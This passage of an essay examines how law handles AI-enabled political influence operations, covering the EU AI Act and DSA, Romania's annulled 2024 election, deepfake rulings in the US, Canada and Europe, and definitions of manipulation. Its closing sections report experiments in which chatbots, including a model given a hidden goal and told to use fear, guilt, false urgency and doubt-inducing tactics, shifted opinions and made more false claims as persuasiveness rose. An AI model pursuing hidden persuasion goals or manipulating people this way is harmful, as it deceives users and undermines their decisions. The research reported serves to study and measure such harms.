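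5. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise the company must add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or hold it back.

Independent evaluators normally test the model too. The developer sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, before release and monitors the model afterwards.

The fourth step is the weak point because each developer chooses its own tiers. Two companies could measure the same ability to change people's opinions and disagree about whether it was acceptable. Laboratory tests can help measure this ability but cannot determine how much influence is too much. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which the signatories' taskforce was still discussing how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. An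 operator can also download an open model and run it privately, where its developer cannot see what it writes.

### Labels and political advertising

Disclosure rules apply to both honest and dishonest messages, so an authority can enforce them without deciding whether a message is manipulative. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply with this marking duty. Providers must also design their systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

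Deployers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An agency like LKM might claim this exception by having an employee skim each article, but it would struggle to explain who was responsible for articles published under the names of invented reporters.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, political advertising includes messages by or for political actors, unless they are purely private or commercial, and messages "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a legislative process. Such advertisements must carry a label and identify the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The regulation also forbids targeting people through profiles built on sensitive data such as their ethnicity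 or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU generally cannot buy advertising about an election in the three months before it.

These rules require a label on every advertisement they cover, honest or manipulative, so a manipulative advertisement may comply if it is labelled. The regulation doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Synthetic personas imitate such opinions, so an investigator has to show that a persona is fake before the rules are useful.

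### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election tested this approach before the advertising and labelling rules fully applied. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November, as Armangau (2024) reported for Euronews. He had declared no campaign spending.

On 4 December the president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified documents from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described influencers who took money to promote Georgescu without labelling their videos as election material, and a TikTok user who paid $381,000 to accounts involved in the promotion. The documents compared the methods with earlier Russian campaigns but gave no direct proof that Russia had run this one.

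The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, but on 6 December it annulled the entire election, unanimously and on its own initiative. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, notes that the court relied partly on the intelligence findings. The judges held that undeclared funding and unlabelled promotion had broken electoral law, and that the abuse of platforms' algorithms had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. They also mentioned the opaque use of AI, although the published documents mostly describe coordinated accounts and paid influencers.

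Investigators can check the findings about money and labels against bank records and the videos themselves. The finding about voters was much weaker, because the judges didn't estimate how many people had changed their vote. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections solely on classified intelligence, and that the effect of online campaigning is hard to prove. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu, which would mean that at least part of the supposed foreign operation had a domestic sponsor.

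The European Commission's proceedings against TikTok are narrower. The Commission ordered the company on 5 December 2024 to preserve data about election risks, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*, and opened a formal case on 17 December. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case covers how TikTok managed the risks from coordinated or automated manipulation of its recommendations and from paid political content. The Commission can therefore find a breach without deciding whether the campaign changed the election result or whether Russia was behind it.

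Almost two years later the case was still open. On 8 October 2026 a spokesman said the Commission was requesting a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). TikTok says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. According to the Commission, its election cases have already led TikTok to detect and label political accounts better. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy" (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026).

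The Commission has moved further in cases about TikTok's design than in the election case. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says that TikTok did not adequately assess how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users' physical and mental well-being. This finding about psychological harm doesn't depend on showing that any particular user fell ill. In November 2026 the Commission made another preliminary finding, about recommendations that lead users down a "rabbit hole" of similar videos. TikTok rejected it as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The election case may be delayed partly because investigators have to reconstruct what unknown people did to the recommendations in late 2024, whereas they can examine an autoplay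 feature directly.

### Who decides, who loses and who goes free

Critics complain that these duties leave the definition of manipulation to private companies. Article 34 doesn't explain when an effect on public debate is negative, so employees of TikTok or Meta decide first, and they have an interest in finding their own product safe. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, judges the platforms' assessments partly by whether they consider the design of the service or only its misuse by others, and by whether anyone can measure the effect of the countermeasures.

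Defenders can reply that the Commission can reject a company's assessment. It must hear the company before imposing a fine, and the company can then challenge the fine in court. Each decision should make the duties clearer, much as courts gradually gave meaning to "unfair" in consumer law. But the Commission appears to have issued no final decision on election risks so far. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* looks at elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and finds the picture "sobering". The possible fines are also large enough that a European court might treat them as criminal in substance, which weakens the argument that vague wording is acceptable outside criminal law.

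Companies may also remove lawful speech to protect themselves. A platform risks a large fine if it does too little about misleading posts but usually loses almost nothing by taking down a legitimate one. The political advertising rules have already had a similar effect. Google and Meta responded in autumn 2025 by refusing all political advertisements in the EU, so parties and charities lost a lawful way to reach voters even though no authority had objected to their messages.

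The DSA has safeguards against this. Companies must consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures, give reasons when they remove or demote a post, and let the user appeal. The European Commission also says platforms should show during elections that their moderation doesn't favour particular candidates. These safeguards help users whose posts are removed, but not a charity that can no longer buy an advertisement. Rules about fake accounts threaten lawful opinion less than rules about misleading content do, as long as platforms still allow pseudonyms.

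The other major complaint is that the operator goes unpunished. If TikTok eventually pays a fine, the people who organised the Romanian campaign will lose nothing. After X closed LKM's accounts, LKM could open new ones, at little expense if AI produces the faces and biographies. But when an operator is in a country that won't extradite, closing accounts may be the only practical remedy, and closing them quickly still limits the audience.

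These duties also don't prevent prosecution under other laws, and the data that platforms preserve can be used as evidence. In March 2025 Romanian prosecutors detained a man on suspicion of bribing voters by giving money to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. To prove that charge, they would have to trace the payments and show what they were for, but they wouldn't need a definition of manipulation.

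## Keeping persuasion free and punishing only specific wrongs

Some lawyers think criminal law should do little more about influence operations than it does in cases like the Romanian bribery investigation. They would leave persuasion legal, however one-sided or emotional, and prosecute only recognised wrongs such as bribery, fraud, threats, impersonation and lies about how to vote. In their view, a general ban on manipulation would add little protection and could do a lot of damage.

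The main risk of a ban on manipulation is that a government would use it against its opponents. In 1798 the US Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the government, and John Adams's administration used this Sedition Act against newspaper editors who supported Thomas Jefferson. Defendants could escape conviction by proving that their statements were true, but this was little help to people who had written opinions. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections, and several of the first orders went to opposition politicians. A ban on manipulation would give officials even more discretion, because manipulation is harder to check than falsehood. Italy's only conviction for *plagio*, of a gay writer, suggests that prejudice can influence such judgments. Independent regulators reduce the risk, but a later government can replace them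 while the definition remains in law.

People also censor themselves when they can't tell what a rule prohibits. A campaigner who might be fined over a lawful leaflet has little to gain from printing it. Courts never see these cases because nobody has published anything to prosecute.

Existing law covers much of what AI-enabled operations do. If the personas that torment a journalist threaten violence, their operator commits a crime in most countries. The Malaysian politician whom fake accounts falsely accused of wrongdoing could sue for defamation, and the journalists whose articles LKM rewrote may have copyright claims. An operator who poses as a charity to collect donations commits fraud. Prosecutors or plaintiffs in these cases have to prove a threat, a lie or copying, but they don't have to explain how a message influenced its readers.

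### American law on false speech

This position is strongest in the United States, where the First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts recognise a few narrow exceptions, including fraud, defamation, true threats and incitement to imminent lawless action. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that lying is not one of them.

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made the lie itself a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three. Four of the six justices held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The government can punish fraud and perjury because those lies do further damage, such as taking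 somebody's money or corrupting a trial. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applied a less strict test but agreed that Congress could have written a narrower law. Congress passed one in 2013, which covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

After *Alvarez*, an American legislature can't justify a ban on manipulation just by pointing out that operators lie. If the ban restricts speech because of its subject or message, courts also apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would protect it.

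A law can also fail because it is overbroad, meaning that it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may lawfully punish. A court can strike down such a law even if the state could have punished the challenger's own speech, because other people might otherwise stay silent.

Vagueness is a separate objection, and a recent case suggests how American judges might view wording like that of the EU's AI Act. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act prohibits "dark patterns", interface designs that impair users' choices, if they lead children to do things that a company has reason to know are materially detrimental to their health or well-being. Like Article 5 of the AI Act, this combines an impaired decision with harm. On 12 March 2026 a federal appeals court found the prohibition probably too vague, according to *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a summary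 by the law firm Cooley. But the judges allowed other parts of the Act to take effect. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the ruling, quotes their warning that anyone attacking a law as a whole "must clear a high bar".

### Election deepfakes in American courts

More than half of American states have passed laws on election deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Judges have blocked several of them. The most detailed ruling is about California's AB 2839. This law prohibited realistic fakes of candidates saying or doing things they hadn't, if the fakes were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered fakes about election officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in a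 result.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad using an AI imitation of her voice, challenged the law in September 2024. The satirical website the Babylon Bee later joined him. Judge John Mendez suspended the law within weeks, and California didn't appeal, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a history of the case by Kohls's lawyers.

In his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. California's examples included robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. But the judge found that AB 2839 was one-sided because it prohibited fakes that would hurt a candidate and permitted those that would help. It also let almost anyone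 who received a fake sue over it, whereas defamation law limits claims to the person defamed.

California compared AB 2839 to fraud law. Mendez replied that a fraud victim must have relied on the lie and suffered an actual injury, while AB 2839 required only likely harm. The state then argued that lies meant to deceive and manipulate voters cause a legally recognised harm. Mendez answered that under *Alvarez*, an intention to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough by itself. This is a serious obstacle to any general ban on manipulation in the United States, because legislators would have to require some further injury, and a changed vote is very hard to prove.

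Mendez also found the law too vague, because whether a video harms a candidate depends on who watches it. A satirical clip in which a candidate calls for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. When Mendez asked whether the Harris parody broke the law, California's lawyer took no position. The exemption for satire didn't help, because it required a label that Mendez wrote "would kill the joke" and that would have filled the screen in many of the videos.

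Mendez suggests narrower rules that might survive. California could limit the law to lies that cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. His other suggestion, to rely on fact-checking and rebuttal, is less convincing. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections, but someone who receives a fake in a private message won't see them.

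Mendez had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That decision depended on a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, so it offers little guidance on free speech.

Hawaii went further than California by creating a criminal offence. Its Act 191 prohibited people from distributing deceptive media without a disclaimer in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". Every campaign aims to change how people vote, so almost any effective advertisement could have met this part of the test. Judge Shanlyn Park held the Act unconstitutional in January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake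 Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). According to The Washington Times (2026), Park found that it discriminated by content and by speaker. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire.

An exemption for satire didn't save Montana's 2025 law against distributing election deepfakes within 60 days of voting. The law applies to anyone who knew or should have known that an image was a deepfake, so carelessness can be enough. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, sent voters doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, and some of the politicians complained under the law. Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, reports that the state's election regulator dismissed the complaints on 20 August 2026 because the mailers were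 "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire.

By then the primary election was over, and Bartel's committee was planning more advertisements. On 16 September Judge Susan Watters found that the committee's First Amendment challenge was likely to succeed. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she considered the committee's fear of enforcement legitimate, and that the order protects only Bartel and the committee.

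Minnesota has defended its deepfake law mainly by arguing that the people challenging it aren't at risk. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in January 2025 without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. In Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, the state's attorney general similarly argues that X hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution.

These rulings don't establish that every deepfake law is invalid. Trial judges made them, and appeals courts may disagree. The laws in California and Hawaii also depended on guesses about harm to a candidate, which a better-drafted law could leave out.

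### The European test

European legislatures have more freedom. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that meet three conditions:

- Prescribed by law: the rule must be public and meet the standard of legal certainty.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must serve an aim listed in the article, such as national security, preventing crime or protecting the rights of others.
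- Necessary in a democratic society: the restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate, and the government must give relevant and sufficient reasons for it.

A government can usually establish a legitimate aim by saying that it is protecting voters' rights. Showing that a restriction is necessary is harder, because the European Court of Human Rights leaves governments little room to restrict political speech.

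In *Salov v Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had violated Article 10 by giving a lawyer, Sergey Salov, a suspended five-year prison sentence for passing around a forged newspaper during the 1999 presidential election. The newspaper falsely reported that President Leonid Kuchma had died. Salov hadn't produced the forgery, he had only eight copies, and the Ukrainian courts hadn't shown that he meant to deceive anyone. The Court added that Article 10 doesn't prohibit people from passing on information they strongly suspect is untrue. An operator who invented such a story and spread it through a thousand fake accounts would have a much weaker case.

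The Court can also accept broad restrictions that cover true speech as well as false. In *Animal Defenders International v UK* (2013), it voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. An American court would probably have struck the ban down.

A European legislature could therefore probably prohibit hidden networks of fake accounts during an election. A criminal ban on undefined "manipulation" would be much harder to defend because it would lack legal certainty. An offence that requires a deliberate lie, like the UK's false communications offence, fits Article 10 more easily.

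### Canada's narrow offences

Canada's new election offences avoid most of the faults that Mendez found in California's law. They come from Bill C-25, which became law on 18 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Strong and Free Elections Act*, 2026). Changes to Canadian election law normally don't apply to an election called within the following six months, but Parliament made an exception for these offences. The offences also apply to conduct outside Canada.

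Section 480.1 of the amended Canada Elections Act makes it an offence to create or distribute, with intent to mislead, an image or voice imitation likely to be mistaken for a listed person. The list includes candidates, party leaders, people seeking a party's nomination and election officials. The section also covers audio recordings that falsely represent what one of these people said.

A prosecutor doesn't have to predict how a deepfake would affect the election. The offence covers flattering deepfakes as well as damaging ones, so it doesn't favour a viewpoint. The prosecutor must prove intent to mislead, which protects people who share a deepfake because they believe it is real.

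BetaKit's *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* reports that the Act exempts parody and satire, but under the text published by the Government of Canada, the accused has to establish that the material was "manifestly" for one of those purposes. A comedian whose joke some viewers missed might therefore have to prove that it was obvious. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees the presumption of innocence, so a court may have to decide whether Parliament could put this burden on defendants. Most comedians should not need the exemption, because the offence requires proof of an intention to mislead.

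Section 482.01 deals with statements about voting. It prohibits people and organisations from making or publishing a statement they know is false or misleading, if they intend to affect the results or disrupt the election. The statement must concern one of the following:

- who may vote, or how to register
- where, when or how to vote
- who is standing, or how somebody becomes a candidate
- how officials count the votes or validate the results
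- the results themselves.

This offence covers fewer subjects than the deepfake offence but more methods, including ordinary text that doesn't imitate a real person. Someone who used a synthetic persona to tell people the wrong polling day could be guilty of it. Courts can check most of these statements against official records without judging anyone's politics.

Claims about counting and results are harder, since losing candidates sometimes say their opponents rigged the vote. People could also disagree about what counts as "misleading". The Government of Canada's backgrounder on the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) says the offence won't apply to opinions held in good faith, or to parody and satire. The section doesn't mention parody, so a satirist would have to rely on the knowledge and intent requirements.

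Canadian courts have rejected broader rules. In *R v Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down an offence of knowingly spreading false news likely to injure "a public interest", a phrase that could cover almost anything. In 2021 an Ontario judge struck down a ban on certain false statements about candidates because Parliament had removed the requirement that the speaker know they were false. The new offences appear to take account of both rulings. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-25* (2026), the government's Charter statement on the bill, argues that they cover only intentional conduct and mostly "lower value expression". No Canadian court appears to have tested that argument.

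American courts would probably accept a rule about voting procedure too. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Douglass Mackey's case shows why a specific offence is useful. Before the 2016 presidential election, he posted images on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Federal law had no offence for this, so prosecutors charged him with conspiring against people's right to vote. A jury convicted him, but in July 2025 an appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he had agreed with anyone to mislead voters. Under a rule like Canada's, they wouldn't have needed to prove an agreement.

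A specific offence doesn't guarantee a conviction. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire phone calls, admitted commissioning them, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. However, the federal communications regulator fined him $6 million because the calls displayed a false number, which it could establish without examining how the calls affected voters.

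### Australia's abandoned bill

Australia's government tried a wider approach in 2024. Its misinformation bill covered online content that was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm, such as to elections or public health. The bill would have put duties on platforms instead of punishing the people who posted, with fines of up to 5% of a platform's global turnover. It excluded parody, satire and professional news.

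Opponents argued that platforms would remove contested opinions to avoid the fines, and that officials would end up deciding which political claims were true. Some thought the exemption for news companies made this worse, because a newspaper could have published a claim while an ordinary person who repeated it might have had their post removed. The Greens objected that the bill favoured large media owners and left too much to the technology companies.

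The bill passed the lower house, but the conservative opposition, the Greens and several independent senators refused to support it. On 24 November 2024 the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, withdrew it because it had no chance of passing the Senate. No court had ruled on the bill, so its failure is better evidence that a broad definition struggles to win political support than that such a definition is unlawful. Rowland suggested that parliament pursue narrower measures instead, including rules on sexual deepfakes and on truth in election advertising.

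### Campaigns made of true statements

Supporters of wider laws reply that a careful operator can avoid all of these specific wrongs. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 synthetic personas that share only accurate reports of one candidate's failures. It takes nobody's money, threatens nobody, imitates no real person and gives nobody the wrong polling day. Neither of Canada's new offences would apply, but readers would mistake one client's opinion for that of thousands of people. The Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles used much the same method.

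Rebuttal, the remedy that American judges prefer, does little against such a campaign because opponents have nothing to correct in an accurate article. They could expose the personas instead, but usually only the platform has the data to do so.

Defenders of narrow rules can answer that accurate information is useful to voters no matter who supplies it. On this view, the only wrong is the false impression of how many people agree, and a legislature could prohibit that without mentioning manipulation. California came close in 2018 with a law against using automated accounts to mislead people about the accounts' artificial identity in order to influence a vote. But that law, as passed, also requires an intent to deceive people about the content of the message, so a campaign of true statements might not violate it.

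A drafter could remove that condition, but in the United States they would then have to deal with *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected Margaret McIntyre's right to hand out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. McIntyre had only left her name off some of the leaflets, and the Court has not decided whether the First Amendment also protects a speaker who pretends to be thousands of different people.

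## Can manipulation be told apart from persuasion?

Unlike a rule against posing as thousands of people, which can avoid the word "manipulation", the EU's ban and the proposals to protect the mind need some way to separate forbidden influence from ordinary argument. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several tests. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on how AI systems change people's minds, and the results fit some of these tests much better than others.

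### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as "hidden influence" that subverts a person's power to decide. A persuader argues openly. Someone who makes threats also acts openly, but leaves the victim without an acceptable choice. The test works well for synthetic personas, because a reader who sees a post by a "nurse in Leeds" doesn't know it is part of a campaign and so has no reason to be on guard.

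The test needs to specify what the manipulator hides. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023), a legal analysis of the draft AI Act, adopts the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's answer that the manipulator hides the intention to influence, even if the content is in full view. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet plays on fear, but every smoker can see that the government wants them to stop. If a tobacco company pays influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, their teenage followers see the cigarettes but don't realize they are there to encourage smoking. The same reasoning applies to personas that share only accurate articles but hide their operators' intention to influence readers.

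Defining manipulation as hidden influence would leave out open manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics such as continual nagging and threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship, and the victim usually knows what is happening. The definition would also cover some harmless influence, such as a doctor speaking slowly to calm a frightened patient without saying why. Legislators can accept leaving out open tactics like these, since nobody wants to prosecute them. To exclude harmless influence, they would have to say which kinds of concealment matter.

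### Weakness, reason and reflection

The same three scholars added a second element in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how the victim makes decisions. The clearest case is an operator who looks for lonely people and offers them friendship to recruit them. Cohen thinks AI makes this more dangerous because it can find an individual's weak points, while the draft Act protected only certain groups.

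Exploiting a weakness isn't always wrong, though. In Cohen's example, an app that helps people stop smoking may use peer pressure and emotional appeals, but its users know this and share its goal. Manipulation can also work without exploiting a weakness. The cloned activist's contacts trusted somebody they knew, which doesn't show poor judgement. If the law counted ordinary trust as a vulnerability, almost any influence would meet the test.

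Another test is whether the influence bypasses reason, as a subliminal image does. This test can miss manipulation that relies on reason. Suppose a politician with no religious faith fills his speeches with biblical references so that devout voters will believe he shares their values. They infer that he would represent them well. That inference is sensible, but it rests on a false belief that he deliberately gave them.

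The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Cohen quotes, treats influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". This definition fits a shopping website that uses a fake countdown clock to hurry customers into buying before they can compare prices. It also allows for degrees of manipulation. But somebody who shouts "Fire!" in a burning theatre also gives the audience no time to reflect, even though the warning helps them. Cohen objects that "sufficiently" leaves too much to the judgement of whoever applies the test, which would matter most in a criminal offence.

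Some philosophers think that no test of this kind can succeed. According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have "crippled" the accounts based on hidden influence, lost autonomy and bypassed reason. Klenk also rejects the most influential alternative, which defines manipulation as trickery, where the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim.

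These criticisms matter less to a legislator than to a philosopher. A legal test can be useful without capturing the essence of manipulation if it covers most serious cases and few innocent ones, and relies on facts a court can establish.

### Two working definitions

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, tried to make the hidden-influence test usable by reinterpreting the word "subliminal" in the AI Act. Psychologists normally call a stimulus subliminal if it is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. A ban limited to such stimuli would achieve little, because their effects are weak, usually disappear within a tenth of a second, and seem to trigger only actions the person already intended. People's senses also differ, so the same sound can be subliminal for one listener and audible to another.

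The proposed definition covers any technique likely to leave people unaware that someone is trying to influence them, how the influence works, or what it does to their decisions, values and beliefs. They may still be fully aware of the message itself. One example is Uber, which discouraged drivers from logging off by telling them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target. Another is a 2014 study in which reordering the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, while many participants noticed nothing.

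Bermúdez and colleagues answer the objection that their definition is too broad by saying that it covers only methods that predictably leave people unaware, and that the Act prohibits these only if they also distort behaviour and are likely to cause harm. That is a reasonable answer for the AI Act, but it wouldn't work for a law without a harm requirement, because most people don't know how a good slogan or a sad piece of music affects them. The paper offers the definition to designers as an ethical guide, not as a standard for legal compliance. It also predates the final, wider ban, under which there is less need for such a broad definition.

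In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, Google DeepMind researchers El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) instead classify what an AI system writes by the method it uses to influence people. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Because the definition depends on likely effects, manipulation doesn't have to be intentional.

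The distinction has the advantage of treating bad methods as a harm in themselves, whether or not they succeed. Rational persuasion can have bad results too, as when good arguments persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal and nobody knows the child is allergic to it. But El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because people mix the two methods. A fitness coach may cite good research on the benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their weight. A court would have to decide whether the shaming made the whole conversation manipulative.

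### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

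They randomly gave the models one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This makes the psychological profiles in the Iranian exile operation look less powerful, although operators can also use profiles to choose whom to contact, which the experiments didn't test.

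A model's persuasiveness depended heavily on how many checkable claims it made, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers used an AI system to check 466,769 claims and found 81% accurate. The system's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be false or misleading.

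The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the study, says a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbot conversations about candidates in real elections. It included 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. According to Science News, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved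 opponents by roughly 10 points. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, and that political advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Supplying factual information was again one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies that Lin and colleagues examined. Chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so a system can change opinions without hiding its purpose. However, few Americans in the study changed whom they planned to vote for. A shift of a few points usually meant that people felt slightly warmer towards a candidate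 they still opposed.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) continued this line of research in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Frontier models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

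The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

These experiments establish that a chatbot can change opinions, because the researchers assigned people to it at random. They are weaker evidence about why, because the limits on the AI in 2026 changed both its speed and the length of its messages, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The experiments also don't predict the effect of a real campaign. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, which a stranger on the internet may not get. They also talked to strangers,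 so the results don't show whether the clone of a trusted friend would be more persuasive.

### Laboratory tests of manipulative behaviour

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether manipulative methods work better than persuasion without them. It recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In one version, the model was told to use manipulative tactics. In the other, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive or invent facts.

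The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. In the conversations about policy, at least one of these appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had orders to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Both versions of the model changed opinions about policy more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the other two subjects, the model was more effective on some measures when it had orders to manipulate. For instance, more people reversed their preference between two supplements.

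Results also varied by tactic. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and these are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, for example.

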